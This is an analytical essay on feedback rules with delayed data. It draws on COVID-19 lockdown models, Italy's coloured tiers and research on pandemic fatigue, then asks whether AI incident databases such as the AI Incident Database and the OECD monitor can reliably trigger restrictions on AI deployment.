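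Feedback can also keep hospital demand within a limit while retaining some flexibility, if the rule accounts for the delay. *Viability and control of a delayed SIR epidemic* (Breda, Della Rossa and Freddi, 2024) derives feedback rules that keep intensive care within capacity in a model with a constant delay. However, that delay is the virus's incubation time, and the paper does not deal with late data.

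### What happens when a threshold rule uses old data

The condition covers only linear controllers, so it doesn't apply to on-off rules. In *Post-Lockdown Abatement of COVID-19 by Fast Periodic Switching*, Bin, Cheung and colleagues (2020) simulated a rule that imposed a lockdown when more than 0.2% of the population was infected and lifted it when the share fell below 0.1%. With up-to-date figures, infections moved back and forth between the two thresholds, as intended. With figures that were two weeks old, infections came in waves that infected 3 to 5% of the population, some 20 times the threshold for imposing a lockdown.

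The waves are about as large as one would expect. To grow 20-fold in two weeks, infections must double a little more than four times, or about once every three days, which is typical of an unrestricted outbreak in early 2020. The delay also makes the lockdown last two weeks longer than necessary, and after the lockdown ends, the next wave again has two weeks to grow before anyone responds.

This simulation is a slightly unfair test of threshold rules, because Bin and colleagues kept thresholds that made sense only for up-to-date data. Austin's thresholds, by contrast, came from simulations that included the lag. Infections grow by about the same factor in two weeks whatever level they start from, so a trigger of 0.01% would have kept the peaks near 0.2%. But the waves would continue at the lower level, and 0.01% of a city of two million is only 200 people, many of whom have no symptoms.

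Bin and colleagues' solution is to open society for a fixed number of days and then close it for a fixed number, over and over, so that day-to-day decisions don't depend on the latest measurements. If the cycle is short, the epidemic behaves almost as if R were constant at its average over the cycle. In their main example, R is 2.4 on open days and 0.42 on closed days. The average is about 0.7 with one open day a week, 0.99 with two, and 1.27 with three, at which point the epidemic grows again.

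Their simulations confirm this. With two open days a week, infections never rose above their starting level of 0.7% of the population, but with three they peaked at 13%. This leaves very little room for error, because the looser of the two schedules that work is barely below the limit.

A second, slower feedback loop provides some protection. Every two weeks or more, it compares the trend in measured infections with the previous period's and adds or removes one open day. This loop also depends on old data, but the delay is tolerable because R stays close to one and infections change slowly. In the simulation with a two-week cycle, the loop settled on a schedule after about ten weeks.

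Bin and colleagues also tested what happens when people do not behave as planned. With two open days in every fourteen, the fixed schedule still worked when lockdown days reduced transmission by only 66%, but it failed at 62.5%. It also worked when people catching up on what they had missed raised infectious contact on open days by 80%, but it failed when contact doubled. The slow loop brought the epidemic back under control in both failed cases. If a lockdown cannot bring R below one, however, the loop removes every open day and the city stays closed.

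The cycle does not give people more freedom overall. As in Report 9's on-off policy, the length of each spell does not change the total time under restriction, and here about 70% of days must be closed to keep infections level. People do gain a timetable they can plan around and much smaller waves. Bin and colleagues stress that they are not epidemiologists and that the scheme needs testing in more realistic models. Casella had noticed that simulations of an early version sometimes ran out of control when the parameters were uncertain.

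### A model in which delay does less damage

Franco (2020), in *A feedback SIR (fSIR) model highlights advantages and limitations*, reached a much milder result. Franco's model has no lockdowns that switch on and off. Instead, people reduce their contacts gradually as infections rise, and R is

R = R₀ / (1 + κ · i)

where R₀ is the reproduction number without any response, i is the share of the population currently infected, and κ is the strength of the response. Franco tested delays with an R₀ of 2.5, an infectious period of 10 days and a κ of 2. A delay of 7 days raised the peak of the epidemic by less than 10%, and a delay of 14 days raised it by 25%.

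Infections in this model initially double every 4.6 days, so a 14-day delay is about three doubling times. That is far beyond Casella's limit, but infections do not run out of control. One reason is that the response is too weak to cause violent swings when it comes late. With a κ of 2, transmission halves only when half the population is infected at the same time. In Franco's equations, infections peak at about 16% of the population when information is prompt, and even at that peak the response reduces transmission by only a quarter.

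The epidemic also slows as fewer people are left to infect. Franco's model includes immunity, which Casella's leaves out, and by the peak about 47% of the population has already caught the virus. Infections would then fall soon even if nobody responded.

Most importantly, Franco's standard for feedback is much easier to meet: the peak only has to be lower than it would be without feedback, which is 23% in this example. The 14-day delay raises the peak to about 20%, which removes more than half of the benefit, but the response still counts as helpful. In Casella's view, a health system would collapse if more than a few percent of the population were infected at once, and the policy fails that standard with or without a delay.

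A stronger response lowers the peak further but prolongs the epidemic. With a κ of 100, so few people had caught the virus after three years that a new outbreak could start as soon as everybody went back to normal. For a related group of models, *Memory Effects in Disease Modelling Through Kernel Estimates with Oscillatory Time History* (2025) proves that such feedback cannot prevent an outbreak, but finds that it reduces the total number of infected people rather than just delaying infections.

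Real responses were much stronger than the one in Franco's delay test. To match the British data up to July 2020, Franco needed a κ of about 1,100, meaning that transmission had halved by the time 0.1% of the population was reported infected. The model could not reproduce Italy's figures, because Italy maintained its strict lockdown while infections fell. The finding that delay has a small effect therefore applies to weak responses, and it would be risky to apply it to actual lockdowns.

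### Holding infections at a constant level

A government can also try to keep infections level by holding R at one. *Planning interventions in a controlled pandemic* (Galante, Ravazzi and colleagues, 2022) showed that this is the least costly way to prevent infections from rising above their current level, as long as each further tightening costs more than the last. Casella's condition does not rule out this policy, because r is zero when R is one.

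Galante and colleagues studied a rule that makes restrictions proportional to the number of infections that would occur without them, as measured d days earlier. For small deviations from the constant level, their model reduces to the equation used above, with r equal to zero and k equal to one divided by the average infectious period. They proved that deviations die out if

d < (π / 2) × average infectious period

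and otherwise grow into larger and larger waves. The limit is about 1.57 infectious periods.

Galante and colleagues assume an average infectious period of 8 days, which gives a delay limit of 12.6 days. Casella's infectious periods are about three days, but the 8 days correspond roughly to Casella's latent and infectious periods combined, because Galante and colleagues don't model a separate latent period. Italy's total delay of 11 to 13 days would have been right at the limit, and France's 14 to 16 days would have exceeded it. By the same equation, a rule that reacts half as strongly tolerates twice the delay, but it takes longer to correct a mistake.

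Averaging the data, as Austin did with its admissions, makes the limit on delay stricter because an average includes older data. If the rule uses a moving average that gives recent days more weight, the limit on the remaining delay falls from 1.57 infectious periods towards one as the weight on older days increases. With an infectious period of 8 days, this could shorten the allowable delay by up to four and a half days.

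The theorem assumes that the number of people who can still catch the virus barely changes, and it covers only small deviations from a level that the government has already reached. It therefore doesn't show how a government could bring a fast-growing outbreak down to that level.

Galante and colleagues also modeled restrictions that depend on the number of patients in hospital. In their model, small deviations always die out if restrictions depend on all hospital patients. If restrictions depend only on intensive-care patients, deviations can grow when restrictions tighten too steeply as the beds fill up, because the intensive-care count lags further behind. The proof covers only restrictions that change gradually, but a lockdown that begins at a fixed number of intensive-care patients is about the steepest response a government can choose.

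## Italy's coloured tiers: adherence to changing restrictions

Italy's experience from November 2020 suggests that a restriction level doesn't have the same effect every time it comes into force, which makes a feedback rule much harder to design. The government classified each region as yellow, orange or red and kept changing the classifications for more than a year. This gave researchers an unusually long record of how people respond when restrictions tighten and relax.

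### The colours and the indicators behind them

Daily confirmed cases in Italy rose from 2 or 3 per 100,000 people in September 2020 to 58 by 13 November. The government tightened national restrictions three times in October and switched to regional tiers on 6 November. The Ministry of Health assigned a colour to each of the 21 regions and autonomous provinces, using 21 indicators in three groups: the level of transmission, the burden on older people and the health system, and the state of the region's monitoring (Manica, Guzzetta and colleagues, 2021, *Impact of tiered restrictions on human activities*).

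The last group is a sensible addition, because a region with overwhelmed laboratories can miss most of its cases and so report few. But few Italians can have worked out the next week's colour from 21 numbers, whereas Austin's residents could follow a single number in the news.

| | Yellow | Orange | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving home | Curfew from 10 pm to 5 am | Same curfew, no travel to other municipalities or regions | Stay at home all day, no travel to other municipalities or regions |
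| Bars and restaurants | Service until 6 pm, then takeaway until 10 pm | Takeaway only, until 10 pm | Takeaway only, until 10 pm |
| Shops | Malls closed at weekends and on holidays | Malls closed at weekends and on holidays | All non-essential shops closed |
| Remote teaching | High schools and universities | High schools and universities | Also the last two years of middle school |

People could still leave home for work, health and other certified reasons. In every tier, masks were compulsory outdoors, cinemas and indoor gyms stayed closed, and public transport ran at half capacity.

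The ministry reviewed the colours every week, but each review used estimates of the reproduction number R that were 14 days old. In the provinces that turned red, R had been roughly 1.3 to 1.4 just before the tiers began. At that rate cases double about every two weeks, so the estimates were about one doubling time out of date. Casella's limit on the delay for steering a growing epidemic is less than a quarter of a doubling time. The delay matters less when a tier is strong enough to push R well below one.

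### What the tiers did to movement and transmission

Manica and colleagues compared R in Italy's 107 provinces in the week before the tiers began with R two to three weeks later. They measured movement with location data from phones.

| | Yellow | Orange | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits to shops and leisure venues, compared with before the pandemic | −30% | −47% | −55% |
| Time spent at home, compared with before the pandemic | +11% | +15% | +17% |
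| Fall in R after the tiers began | 13–19% | 27–38% | 36–45% |
| R two to three weeks later | 0.95–1.02 | 0.80–0.93 | 0.74–0.83 |

The ranges for R show how much the estimates varied between versions of the statistical model. The 95% confidence intervals are wider, and those for orange and red overlap. In one version, which used whole regions instead of provinces, the estimated fall in yellow was only 7%.

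Infections therefore stayed roughly level under yellow. With the average of 6.7 days between one infection and the next that Manica and colleagues assumed, infections would halve in 17 to 26 days under red and in 23 to 65 days under orange. The data don't show whether red's added restrictions, closing the shops and keeping everyone at home, shortened the halving time by a few days or by more than a month.

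Even the red tier was much milder than the spring 2020 lockdown, when visits to shops and leisure venues fell by over 75% and time at home rose by 27%.

However, Italy did not assign the colours at random. Red went mostly to places where R was high, and unusually high values tend to fall somewhat on their own. Some of the fall may also be a late effect of October's national restrictions, although Manica and colleagues expect this to be small. They estimate that growing immunity alone lowered R by about 3%, which could account for roughly a fifth of the fall under yellow. They also say that their design cannot separate the effect of the rules from changes people made voluntarily.

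Their estimate for hospitals is probably too high. They calculated that the tiers prevented about 24,500 admissions between 6 and 25 November, or 36% of the number they projected if R had stayed at its early-November value. But if admissions lag infections by 11 or 12 days, as in Austria, most patients admitted before 17 November caught the virus before the tiers existed. Some of the reduction must be due to the October restrictions, or to people already being more careful.

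### How the effect wore off

Manica and colleagues noticed signs of slackening in the red regions, but they had less than three weeks of data. Delussu, Tizzoni and Gauvin (2022), in *Evidence of pandemic fatigue associated with stricter tiered COVID-19 restrictions*, followed the regions until the end of May 2021. They measured how many small map squares Facebook users visited each day and how much time Google users spent at home. Their model separates a general trend since November from an additional trend that restarts whenever a region changes colour.

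Movement rose by 0.08 percentage points a day throughout the period. Under red it rose by a further 0.16 points a day, with no significant additional rise under orange or yellow. Movement therefore rose by about 1 point over two weeks of yellow and about 3 points over two weeks of red. Delussu and colleagues summarize this as adherence falling twice as fast under red. Their coefficients give a factor of about three for movement and one and a half for time at home, so "twice" is a fair but imprecise summary.

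The general trend reduced adherence more over the seven months. In the model, movement in the Abruzzo region was 41% below normal at the start of a red tier in early November and 21% below at the start of a yellow one. By the end of May, the trend had raised movement by about 17 percentage points. Movement under a new red tier would then have started at 24% below normal, barely lower than under yellow in November.

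The season may explain some of the rise in movement, because people go out more in May than in November and the model has no term for this. Vaccination may also have contributed, since about 30% of Italians had received a vaccine by mid-May. More movement does not necessarily mean more rule-breaking, because the rules allowed trips to work. The season explains the faster rise under the red tier less convincingly, since regions entered and left that tier at different times.

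A feedback rule therefore relies on restrictions that weaken while they are in force. Suppose that red initially cuts R by 40%, from 1.35 to 0.81, so that infections halve in 23 days. In Abruzzo's figures, a red tier loses about a sixth of its effect on movement in a month. If its effect on R faded equally fast, R would be 0.90 after a month and halving would take about 45 days. *Lockdowns lose one third of their impact on mobility in a month*, a comparison across countries, found faster fading. With a loss of one third, R would be 0.99 and infections would practically stop falling. A release threshold calculated from the tier's first few weeks might then never be reached, and the tier would stay in place.

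This could be a reason to prefer short, strict restrictions to long ones. Delussu and colleagues make the same point and warn against reading their results as a case for milder tiers.

### The dispute over pandemic fatigue

Many officials and journalists attributed such declines to "pandemic fatigue", the idea that people gradually grow tired of following the rules. The idea was influential before anyone had good data on it. On 9 March 2020, the British government's chief medical officer, Chris Whitty, warned that people would tire of restrictions imposed too early. Within a week, 681 behavioural scientists had signed an open letter asking for the evidence, according to Harvey's *Behavioral Fatigue* (2020). Harvey, who signed the letter, thinks the idea was at least partly responsible for delaying the British lockdown until 23 March. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary*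 cites modelling in which locking down a week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England by July.

Petherick, Goldszmidt and colleagues (2021) conducted the broadest study of adherence, *A worldwide assessment of changes in adherence to COVID-19 protective behaviours*. They combined nearly 239,000 survey responses from 14 countries with phone data from 124 countries and adjusted for how strict the rules were at the time. In the first month of restrictions, people spent much more time at home than usual, but five months later that increase had shrunk by 44%. The decline then slowed and partly reversed. Mask wearing kept rising faster than the rules required.

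People kept wearing masks even as they distanced less, which suggests that they had not simply stopped caring about the virus. Petherick and colleagues suspect that distancing becomes harder the longer it lasts, while wearing a mask becomes a habit, like wearing a seat belt. But masks were scarce at first, which could also explain some of the difference, and enforcement may have changed in ways that nobody recorded. Money does not seem to explain the decline in distancing, which was no faster in low-income countries than in rich ones.

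Several psychologists doubted that there was much of a decline to explain. In The BMJ's *The concept of “fatigue” in tackling covid-19* (2020), Susan Michie, Robert West and Harvey cited British surveys in which most people kept following most of the rules. Complete adherence had slipped at first but had barely changed since July. Reicher and Drury, in *Pandemic fatigue* (2021), put adherence to distancing and mask rules at 90% or more, even in the second lockdown. Adherence to self-isolation among infected people and their contacts was only about 18%, and had been low all along. Reicher and Drury conclude that breaking the rules was "a matter of practicality, not psychology". Poorer people were as willing to isolate as richer people but much less able to, and in New York, where the city offered money, hotel rooms and food, adherence reportedly reached 95%.

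These findings conflict less than they seem to, because a person can follow every rule most of the time, say so in a survey, and still make two more trips a week than in the spring. The surveys also covered one country in 2020, before the long winter that Delussu and colleagues studied. Later evidence is just as mixed. Gootjes, de Wit and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the dynamics and interplay of public support and adherence*, followed 20,475 Dutch people from December 2020 to March 2022 and found no general decline in adherence. People kept less and less distance, but more of them got tested when they had symptoms, and mask wearing on public transport fell only slightly.

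People report feeling pandemic fatigue. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Pandemic fatigue and associated factors*, pooled 23 surveys and estimated that about half of the respondents had it, though results varied widely between surveys and each survey covered only one point in time. Fatigue also seems to affect what people plan to do. In an online experiment with 1,584 participants, *Development and validation of the pandemic fatigue scale* found that inducing the loss of motivation lowered people's intention to follow the recommendations, though a weaker intention may not change what they do.

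Harvey suggests a test that is directly relevant to threshold rules. If fatigue works like tired muscles, people should recover during a break and comply better when the restrictions return. If they comply worse, the cause is something else, such as lost trust or a new view of the risk. In Italy, the general decline in adherence continued through all the changes of colour, so the easier weeks apparently did not restore it. But the yellow tier still included a curfew, so it may not have been much of a break.

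The cause of poor adherence makes little difference to how effective a tier will be next month, but it affects how a government should respond. Shorter restrictions help when people are weary, while people who can't afford to miss work need sick pay.

### Voluntary caution as a second feedback loop

People also restrict themselves when the reported figures get worse, which creates a second feedback loop alongside the official rule. Franco's model includes only this voluntary response. In China and France, the epidemic's growth slowed in early 2020 before any lockdown began.

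Some of the best evidence is the late rebound in distancing that Petherick and colleagues found, which offset 18% of the earlier decline in the surveys. Once they accounted for the trend in deaths, online searches about COVID-19 and the temperature, it offset only 5%. Much of the rebound therefore looks like a response to the autumn wave or to colder weather. Distancing can also fall as worry fades. Harvey reports that surveys in Hong Kong showed the two declining together during the 2009 influenza pandemic.

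A restriction that reduces cases can make people feel safer and go out more, which weakens the restriction and looks like fatigue. Delussu and colleagues checked for this by adding regional cases, hospital admissions or intensive-care admissions to their model, and the decline in adherence hardly changed. This suggests that falling numbers don't fully explain the decline, although people may judge the danger by national news or by what happens to their friends rather than by regional figures.

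The second loop makes a tier's strength harder to estimate. Italy introduced its tiers when hospitals were filling up and many people were frightened. A government that imposed the red tier earlier, while hospitals were still quiet, might get less cooperation from the public and a smaller fall in R.

Voluntary caution can also make the total response too strong. In the simple equation for a delayed correction, the public's response adds to the government's. If the growth rate times the delay is 0.5, the swings keep getting larger once the combined strength exceeds about 2.5 times the growth rate. If voluntary caution already contributes 1.5 times the growth rate and people rely on the same late figures, the government can add only about as much as the growth rate before this happens. A rule that would be stable on its own could therefore cause waves once the public also reacts.

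People who have already cut back voluntarily may also have less patience for official restrictions. In the cross-country lockdown study, movement rebounded more in countries where people had cut back before the order. But the correlation across 59 countries was weak, at −0.23, and could be due to chance.

### If a few companies had to comply

Italy's tiers depended on the daily decisions of tens of millions of people, such as whether to visit a friend. The government could not observe most of these decisions, so it inferred them from phone data and surveys. Whether people complied depended on their income, housing and confidence in others. Petherick and colleagues found that distancing declined less in countries where people generally trust strangers, while trust in institutions made little difference. Trust in strangers may matter because staying at home achieves little if everybody else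 goes out.

Most of this changes when the restrictions apply to a few companies under permit. A regulator that caps a fleet of driverless taxis can check the vehicle records every day and withdraw the permit if the company exceeds the cap. It can also bind all competitors to the same terms, so that no company has to trust its rivals to hold back. The regulator can then verify how much a restriction limits activity. For an AI model, this holds only as long as users don't move to an unrestricted one.

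Each month under a strict cap adds to a company's lost revenue and gives it a stronger reason to go to court, lobby for a looser cap or interpret the terms generously, even though companies don't tire of restrictions as people do. One company with good lawyers can weaken a restriction level for everyone, which no single Italian could do by ignoring the curfew.

After bad news, a company may also withdraw a product to protect its reputation before any regulator acts. This could shorten the total delay considerably, though the company would also decide how long to stay cautious.

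The greatest new difficulty with using incident rates for AI is that the indicator would often depend on reports from the companies facing restrictions. In Italy, hospitals and laboratories supplied the counts, while the restrictions fell mainly on other people. A company is often the first to learn of an incident with its own system, and sometimes the only one. If each reported incident brings a restriction closer, the company has a reason not to report it, and a falling incident rate may only mean that companies are reporting fewer incidents.

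## What AI incident records can and cannot measure

Public databases of AI incidents rely mostly on journalists, rather than on companies reporting their own failures. The number of reported incidents can rise because systems have become more dangerous, because more people use them, or because editors have become more interested, and the count alone doesn't show which. When researchers compared news reports about driverless cars with official collision records from California, the two had almost nothing in common.

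### How the two main databases collect cases

The AI Incident Database depends on volunteers. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) counted 5,866 submissions, 4,932 of them from 123 named contributors. Most submissions are news articles that a contributor happened to read. Human editors then sort the submissions into separate incidents.

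The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes an automated process. A news service processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event, and language models then classify each event as an incident, a hazard or neither. The grouping covers only four days at a time, so a court case or a retrospective article can create a new entry for an old incident.

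In early December 2026, the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 19,565 incidents and hazards. Entry numbers in the AI Incident Database's *Large language model developers* list had reached at least 1783. The OECD's total is much larger partly because it includes warnings. Six of its nine entries dated 2 December were hazards, including Elon Musk saying that AI could wipe out humanity and the Greek prime minister telling students about fake videos. Another entry concerned Anthropic's use of pirated books, which had been in the news for more than a year.

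The volunteers' count depends on where people look. The AI Incident Database added 148 entries from May to July 2026, up from 108 in Atherton's roundup for November to January. At least 15 of the 148 concern Kosovo, which has fewer than two million inhabitants. Atherton had noticed manipulated videos around an election there and searched the local press for earlier cases. Atherton (2026) warns in *AI Incident Roundup* against reading such clusters as a measure of harm.

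Such searches also change the figures for past years, as Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) points out. The most recent months are always the least complete, so a fall at the end of the series may disappear later.

### Three quantities in one number

A count of reported incidents is roughly the product of three things:

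reported incidents = hazard rate × exposure × share of incidents reported

Suppose a chatbot becomes half as likely to give dangerous advice in each conversation, but people hold three times as many conversations with it and the press reports twice as large a share of the failures. The number of reported incidents would triple, and a regulator relying on that count would tighten restrictions on a product that had become twice as safe per conversation.

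Booth (2026), writing in TIME, presented a 50% annual rise in reported incidents between 2022 and 2024 as a sign that AI's potential for harm had become clearer, but the OECD notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. Neither figure shows whether AI is becoming more harmful. The share, for example, also falls when newspapers print more about AI companies' stock prices.

The share of cases that get reported varies greatly by type of harm. Before a harm can enter a database, somebody has to notice it, recognise that an AI system played a part, keep a record and tell someone else. If half the remaining cases passed each step, one in sixteen would be reported. A fatal robotaxi crash almost always is. Mengesha and colleagues contrast such a crash with a credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English, a harm that may never be reported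 anywhere.

Incident records can also miss incidents inside companies. *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands* (Marcus, 2026) relays an Axios report of tens of thousands of incidents involving AI agents at OpenAI and elsewhere, most of which are not known to have caused real-world harm. Atherton's roundup for May to July has 11 entries in the category that covers such agents.

### The test against California's collision reports

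To test how much can be learned from a news-based record, Abraham and colleagues compared 75 driverless-car incidents from the AI Incident Database with the collision reports that companies testing such cars in California must file within ten days. The 75 incidents were dated between July 2014 and February 2025. The researchers say the comparison covers 85 months, but the dates they give for it, January 2019 to February 2025, span only 74.

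The two monthly series had a correlation of 0.123, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Shifting one series by up to six months raised the correlation to at most 0.199, which could still be chance, so late reporting doesn't explain the mismatch.

They also sorted the months into six phases borrowed from epidemics. A harm first has no evidenced occurrence, then occurs rarely, expands rapidly and settles at a high level, called "endemic and unmitigated". If countermeasures work, it becomes "endemic and mitigated" and finally "rare and mitigated". A program assigned a phase to each month in each series, based on the level and the recent trend. The phases matched across the series in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.062.

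The comparison itself partly produces this result. In 46 of the 85 months, the news record contained no incident, and the program assigned those months a phase that never occurs in the official series, so they could not match. In the other 39 months, the phases matched 13 times, compared with about 8 expected by chance. This small improvement over chance is not enough evidence for a city to cap a taxi fleet.

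The news record is too sparse to reveal changes in the incident rate quickly. It averages 0.6 incidents a month, while companies filed roughly ten collision reports a month. If the true rate doubled, the official reports would probably show it within a month or two, but the news record would take about a year.

Incidents also entered the database late, an average of 170 days after they happened. The median was only about 17 days, based on the delay curve that Abraham and colleagues fitted, so a minority of very late entries accounts for most of that average.

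Risk estimated from news reports can rise even when incidents fall. In October 2023, the company Cruise suspended its driverless cars after one of them dragged a pedestrian. Its collisions fell from between six and eight a month to almost none, but the estimated risk rose because the press was covering the suspension. A feedback rule based on that estimate would have tightened restrictions on cars that were already out of service.

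Abraham and colleagues also divided incidents by miles driven for the four years with California mileage data. The rate seemed to fall while the raw count stayed flat, and they suggest that growing use rather than growing danger explains the incidents. But the fall was not statistically significant (p = 0.274). Even if the cars had not changed, chance would produce a trend at least this strong more than a quarter of the time. The calculation also divides incidents from several states by miles from California alone.

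### Deepfakes and the limits of recall

Nobody keeps official records of deepfakes, the AI-made images, videos and voices that imitate real people, so Abraham and colleagues had to use substitutes. They used 296 incidents from March 2017 to September 2025. They estimated exposure from the stars, a kind of public bookmark, that users of the code-sharing site GitHub had given to eight deepfake programs, halving each star's weight every two years. They estimated press attention from Google searches for "deepfake". They then used a statistical model to predict the number of incidents in each month and examined how far the actual number differed from the prediction.

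This signal jumped in March 2022, about a year before the raw count surged. It then averaged 0.43 standard deviations above its long-run mean over the remaining 43 months of data. The paper calls this phase endemic and unmitigated.

Reported deepfake incidents clearly increased, from fewer than one a month before the break to 6.5 a month after it. The date of the break and the phase are much less certain. A rerun with the same two-year weighting put the break in September 2021. When the algorithm splits the period more finely, the high level begins only in January 2023, and from February 2025 the signal is back near its mean. Those last eight months had 13.2 incidents a month, more than any earlier period. The six-phase rules still label them "rare and mitigated" because the exposure estimate had grown so much, and a restriction tied to that label would have been lifted when the monthly count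 was highest.

Abraham and colleagues argue that even a reliable signal is of little use if no company or agency can withdraw the tool. When an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018, Uber suspended its tests within nine days, and regulators knew which other companies to contact. In contrast, users had copied the deepfake programs thousands of times before any government acted, and each copy keeps working even if the original disappears.

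This is convincing for the programs themselves. But lockdowns worked even though nobody could recall the coronavirus, because they reduced the contacts through which it spread. The equivalent for deepfakes would be to limit the services people use to make and share them. Abraham and colleagues suggest limits on cloud providers, companies that sell access to models, and hosting platforms. Their main evidence that such limits work is what happened after the video platform TikTok changed its rules in August 2020.

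### How far to trust the TikTok estimate

For each of 22 policies and initiatives, Abraham and colleagues compared the average signal in the three months before with the three months after. These are four of the results, with p-values that already allow for the number of comparisons:

| Measure | Date | Change in the signal (standard deviations) | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook's competition for deepfake detectors | December 2019 | +1.77 | 0.006 |
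| TikTok's policy update | August 2020 | −1.78 | 0.002 |
| Bletchley Declaration | November 2023 | +0.44 | 0.288 |
| EU AI Act enters into force | August 2024 | +0.29 | 0.068 |

They conclude that platform measures can suppress deepfake harm, while national and international frameworks can't reach anonymous users. The estimates hardly support this conclusion, though it may well be true. In 2020 the database recorded about 0.3 deepfake incidents a month, so a three-month window contained about one. TikTok's apparent success could depend on whether a single incident happened in July or in September.

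The decline also started too early for TikTok's update to explain it. In the finer split of the data, the quiet period begins in July 2020, a month before the update, and the paper describes it as COVID-era suppression.

Facebook's competition to build deepfake-detection software is another reason for doubt, because its estimated effect is as large as TikTok's but in the opposite direction. Anyone who credits TikTok with the fall should also blame the competition for a rise in deepfakes. The method also can't separate the competition's effect from those of a Californian law and Facebook's own ban, which followed within about five weeks.

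The later frameworks did not get a fair test. The Bletchley Declaration was a joint statement by governments at a summit and restricted nothing. The EU AI Act's first prohibitions took effect six months after it entered into force, by which time the three-month window had closed.

Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that their comparisons are descriptive. A better study would count deepfakes on TikTok before and after the update and compare the change with the change on platforms that kept their old rules.

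### Separate trends for harm and exposure

Mengesha and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the phase paper, start with a narrower question, in which the analyst has to specify who or what is at risk, what exposes them, which event counts as harm, and over what period. One of their questions is in how many conversations per year a US user seeks support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm and an AI system encourages such thoughts or fails to discourage them.

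The analyst then estimates total harm and exposure separately for two periods and divides one by the other. The two trends give four possible trajectories:

| | Exposure rising | Exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| Harm per exposure rising | Escalating: urgent response | Concentrating: protect those still exposed |
| Harm per exposure falling | Mitigating: keep monitoring | Receding: continue as before |

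Direct measurements are the best evidence, followed by combinations of partial sources and then by expert estimates. If the experts cannot agree, or their plausible range spans more than a factor of 100, the analyst gives no estimate. The analyst attaches a margin of error to each estimate, and a simulation turns these margins into a probability for each trajectory.

The self-harm question shows how much depends on the way of counting:

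| What is counted | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 |
| Cases of harm a language model read from those entries | 2 | 10,014 to 110,025 |
| Matching entries in the OECD monitor | 8 | 77 |
| Cases of harm in the OECD entries, without duplicates and composite reports | 1 | 4 |
| Estimated number of conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million |

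Two composite entries account for almost all of the increase in the second row. One concerned an OpenAI statement about how many users show signs of suicidal thinking, and the other concerned an assessment of chatbot characters that promote various harms. Neither text describes an individual case, but an automatic trigger based on this row would have registered at least a 5,000-fold increase in a year.

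For the last row, Mengesha and colleagues combined estimates of user numbers with two figures from OpenAI: the share of weekly ChatGPT users whose conversations include explicit signs of possible suicidal planning (about 0.15%), and the rate at which its models responded badly in tests. They estimate that exposure tripled from 4 million to 12 million conversations, while harm grew by a factor of about 1.7 because the share of conversations that went wrong fell from 60% to 33%. They classify the trajectory as mitigating, with a probability of 58.6%, against 31.6% for unclassifiable and 9.8% for escalating.

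The estimate calculates harm as exposure multiplied by the rate of bad responses, so the improvement comes entirely from OpenAI's own tests. Those tests used deliberately difficult conversations, so 60% is probably too high for ordinary ones. The estimate also assumes that all other chatbots improved at the same pace as ChatGPT. A regulator who used this number to decide on restrictions would be relying on OpenAI's tests to judge both OpenAI and its competitors.

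As with the capped taxi fleet, the outcome depends on which indicator the rule uses. In 2025, a rule that limits total harm would have tightened the limits on deployment, while a rule based on the hazard rate would have relaxed them.

Mengesha and colleagues abstained on three of their four other questions: AI-enabled cyberattacks on large financial firms, wrongful arrests after facial-recognition errors, and investment scams that use deepfakes. Complaints to the FBI about investment fraud of all kinds rose from about 48,000 in 2024 to 73,000 in 2025, but nobody knows how many people the scammers approached. Abstaining is honest, but a feedback rule needs a default for periods when there is no estimate. If the default is to keep the current restriction level, a company that is still unrestricted could stay that way by publishing nothing.

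The method is also slow, since it compares whole years. A spike that came and went within one year would look like steady change.

### Expert panels or automatic triggers

Because the statistics performed poorly, Abraham and colleagues want expert panels to declare which phase a harm has reached. Their results support this. The program put driverless cars in "rapid expansion" in February 2025, when the adjusted count for the month was four incidents, although they forecast 0.8 for the following months. Raising one threshold slightly moved 26 months, a fifth of the record, from "unmitigated" to "mitigated". These were probably months with a single incident.

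Abraham and colleagues read the car incidents themselves, without an independent panel, and picked out three turning points: Waymo's first incident in February 2016, Cruise's arrival in June 2022 and its withdrawal in October 2023. The first came before the official series began. They matched the other two with breaks an algorithm had found in the official data, apparently those of December 2021 and August 2023. If so, the matches are off by six months and two months. They missed the algorithm's other three breaks.

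The same algorithm, applied to the news record, found two of the five official breaks to the exact month. Expert reading does find boundaries that the statistics miss, as the conference abstract by Abraham and colleagues states, but the statistics also found some that the experts missed.

A more serious problem is that the experts assumed companies rarely make their cars more dangerous, so they took incidents to reflect mainly how many miles the cars drive. A panel that assumes this will struggle to notice when a software update makes the cars more dangerous, which is what a regulator needs to know.

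A proper test would be to give several panels the news record up to a certain date, without the official data, and ask each to name the phase. Comparing their answers with the official series would show whether the panels are right, and comparing the answers with each other would show whether it matters who sits on a panel. It probably does, because people disagree even on the easier judgement of whether an incident matches a monitoring question. When three or four people made that judgement, Mengesha and colleagues found an average kappa between them of 0.56 for car injuries and 0.68 for chatbots.

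News coverage can also give an expert's claim much more weight than its evidence supports. In February 2026, the AI Incident Database's blog called deepfake-enabled fraud "a default business model". Abraham and colleagues recount that The Guardian reported this four days later as a study's finding.

Panels can hesitate, too, as Austin's officials did when admissions approached their threshold. One compromise would be to require the panel to meet within a few days of the incident count reaching a threshold, and to publish its reasons if it leaves the restrictions unchanged. The panel could still reject a false alarm like the one after Cruise's suspension.

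### What mandatory data would change

Measuring driverless car crashes avoids much of this guesswork because US companies have to report certain crashes to the federal government. Mengesha and colleagues found 537 relevant reports for 2024 and 1,021 for 2025. They estimate that the cars drove 57 million miles in the first year and 187 million in the second. Crashes per million miles therefore fell from about 9.4 to 5.4, and the simulation gives a 91% probability of "mitigating".

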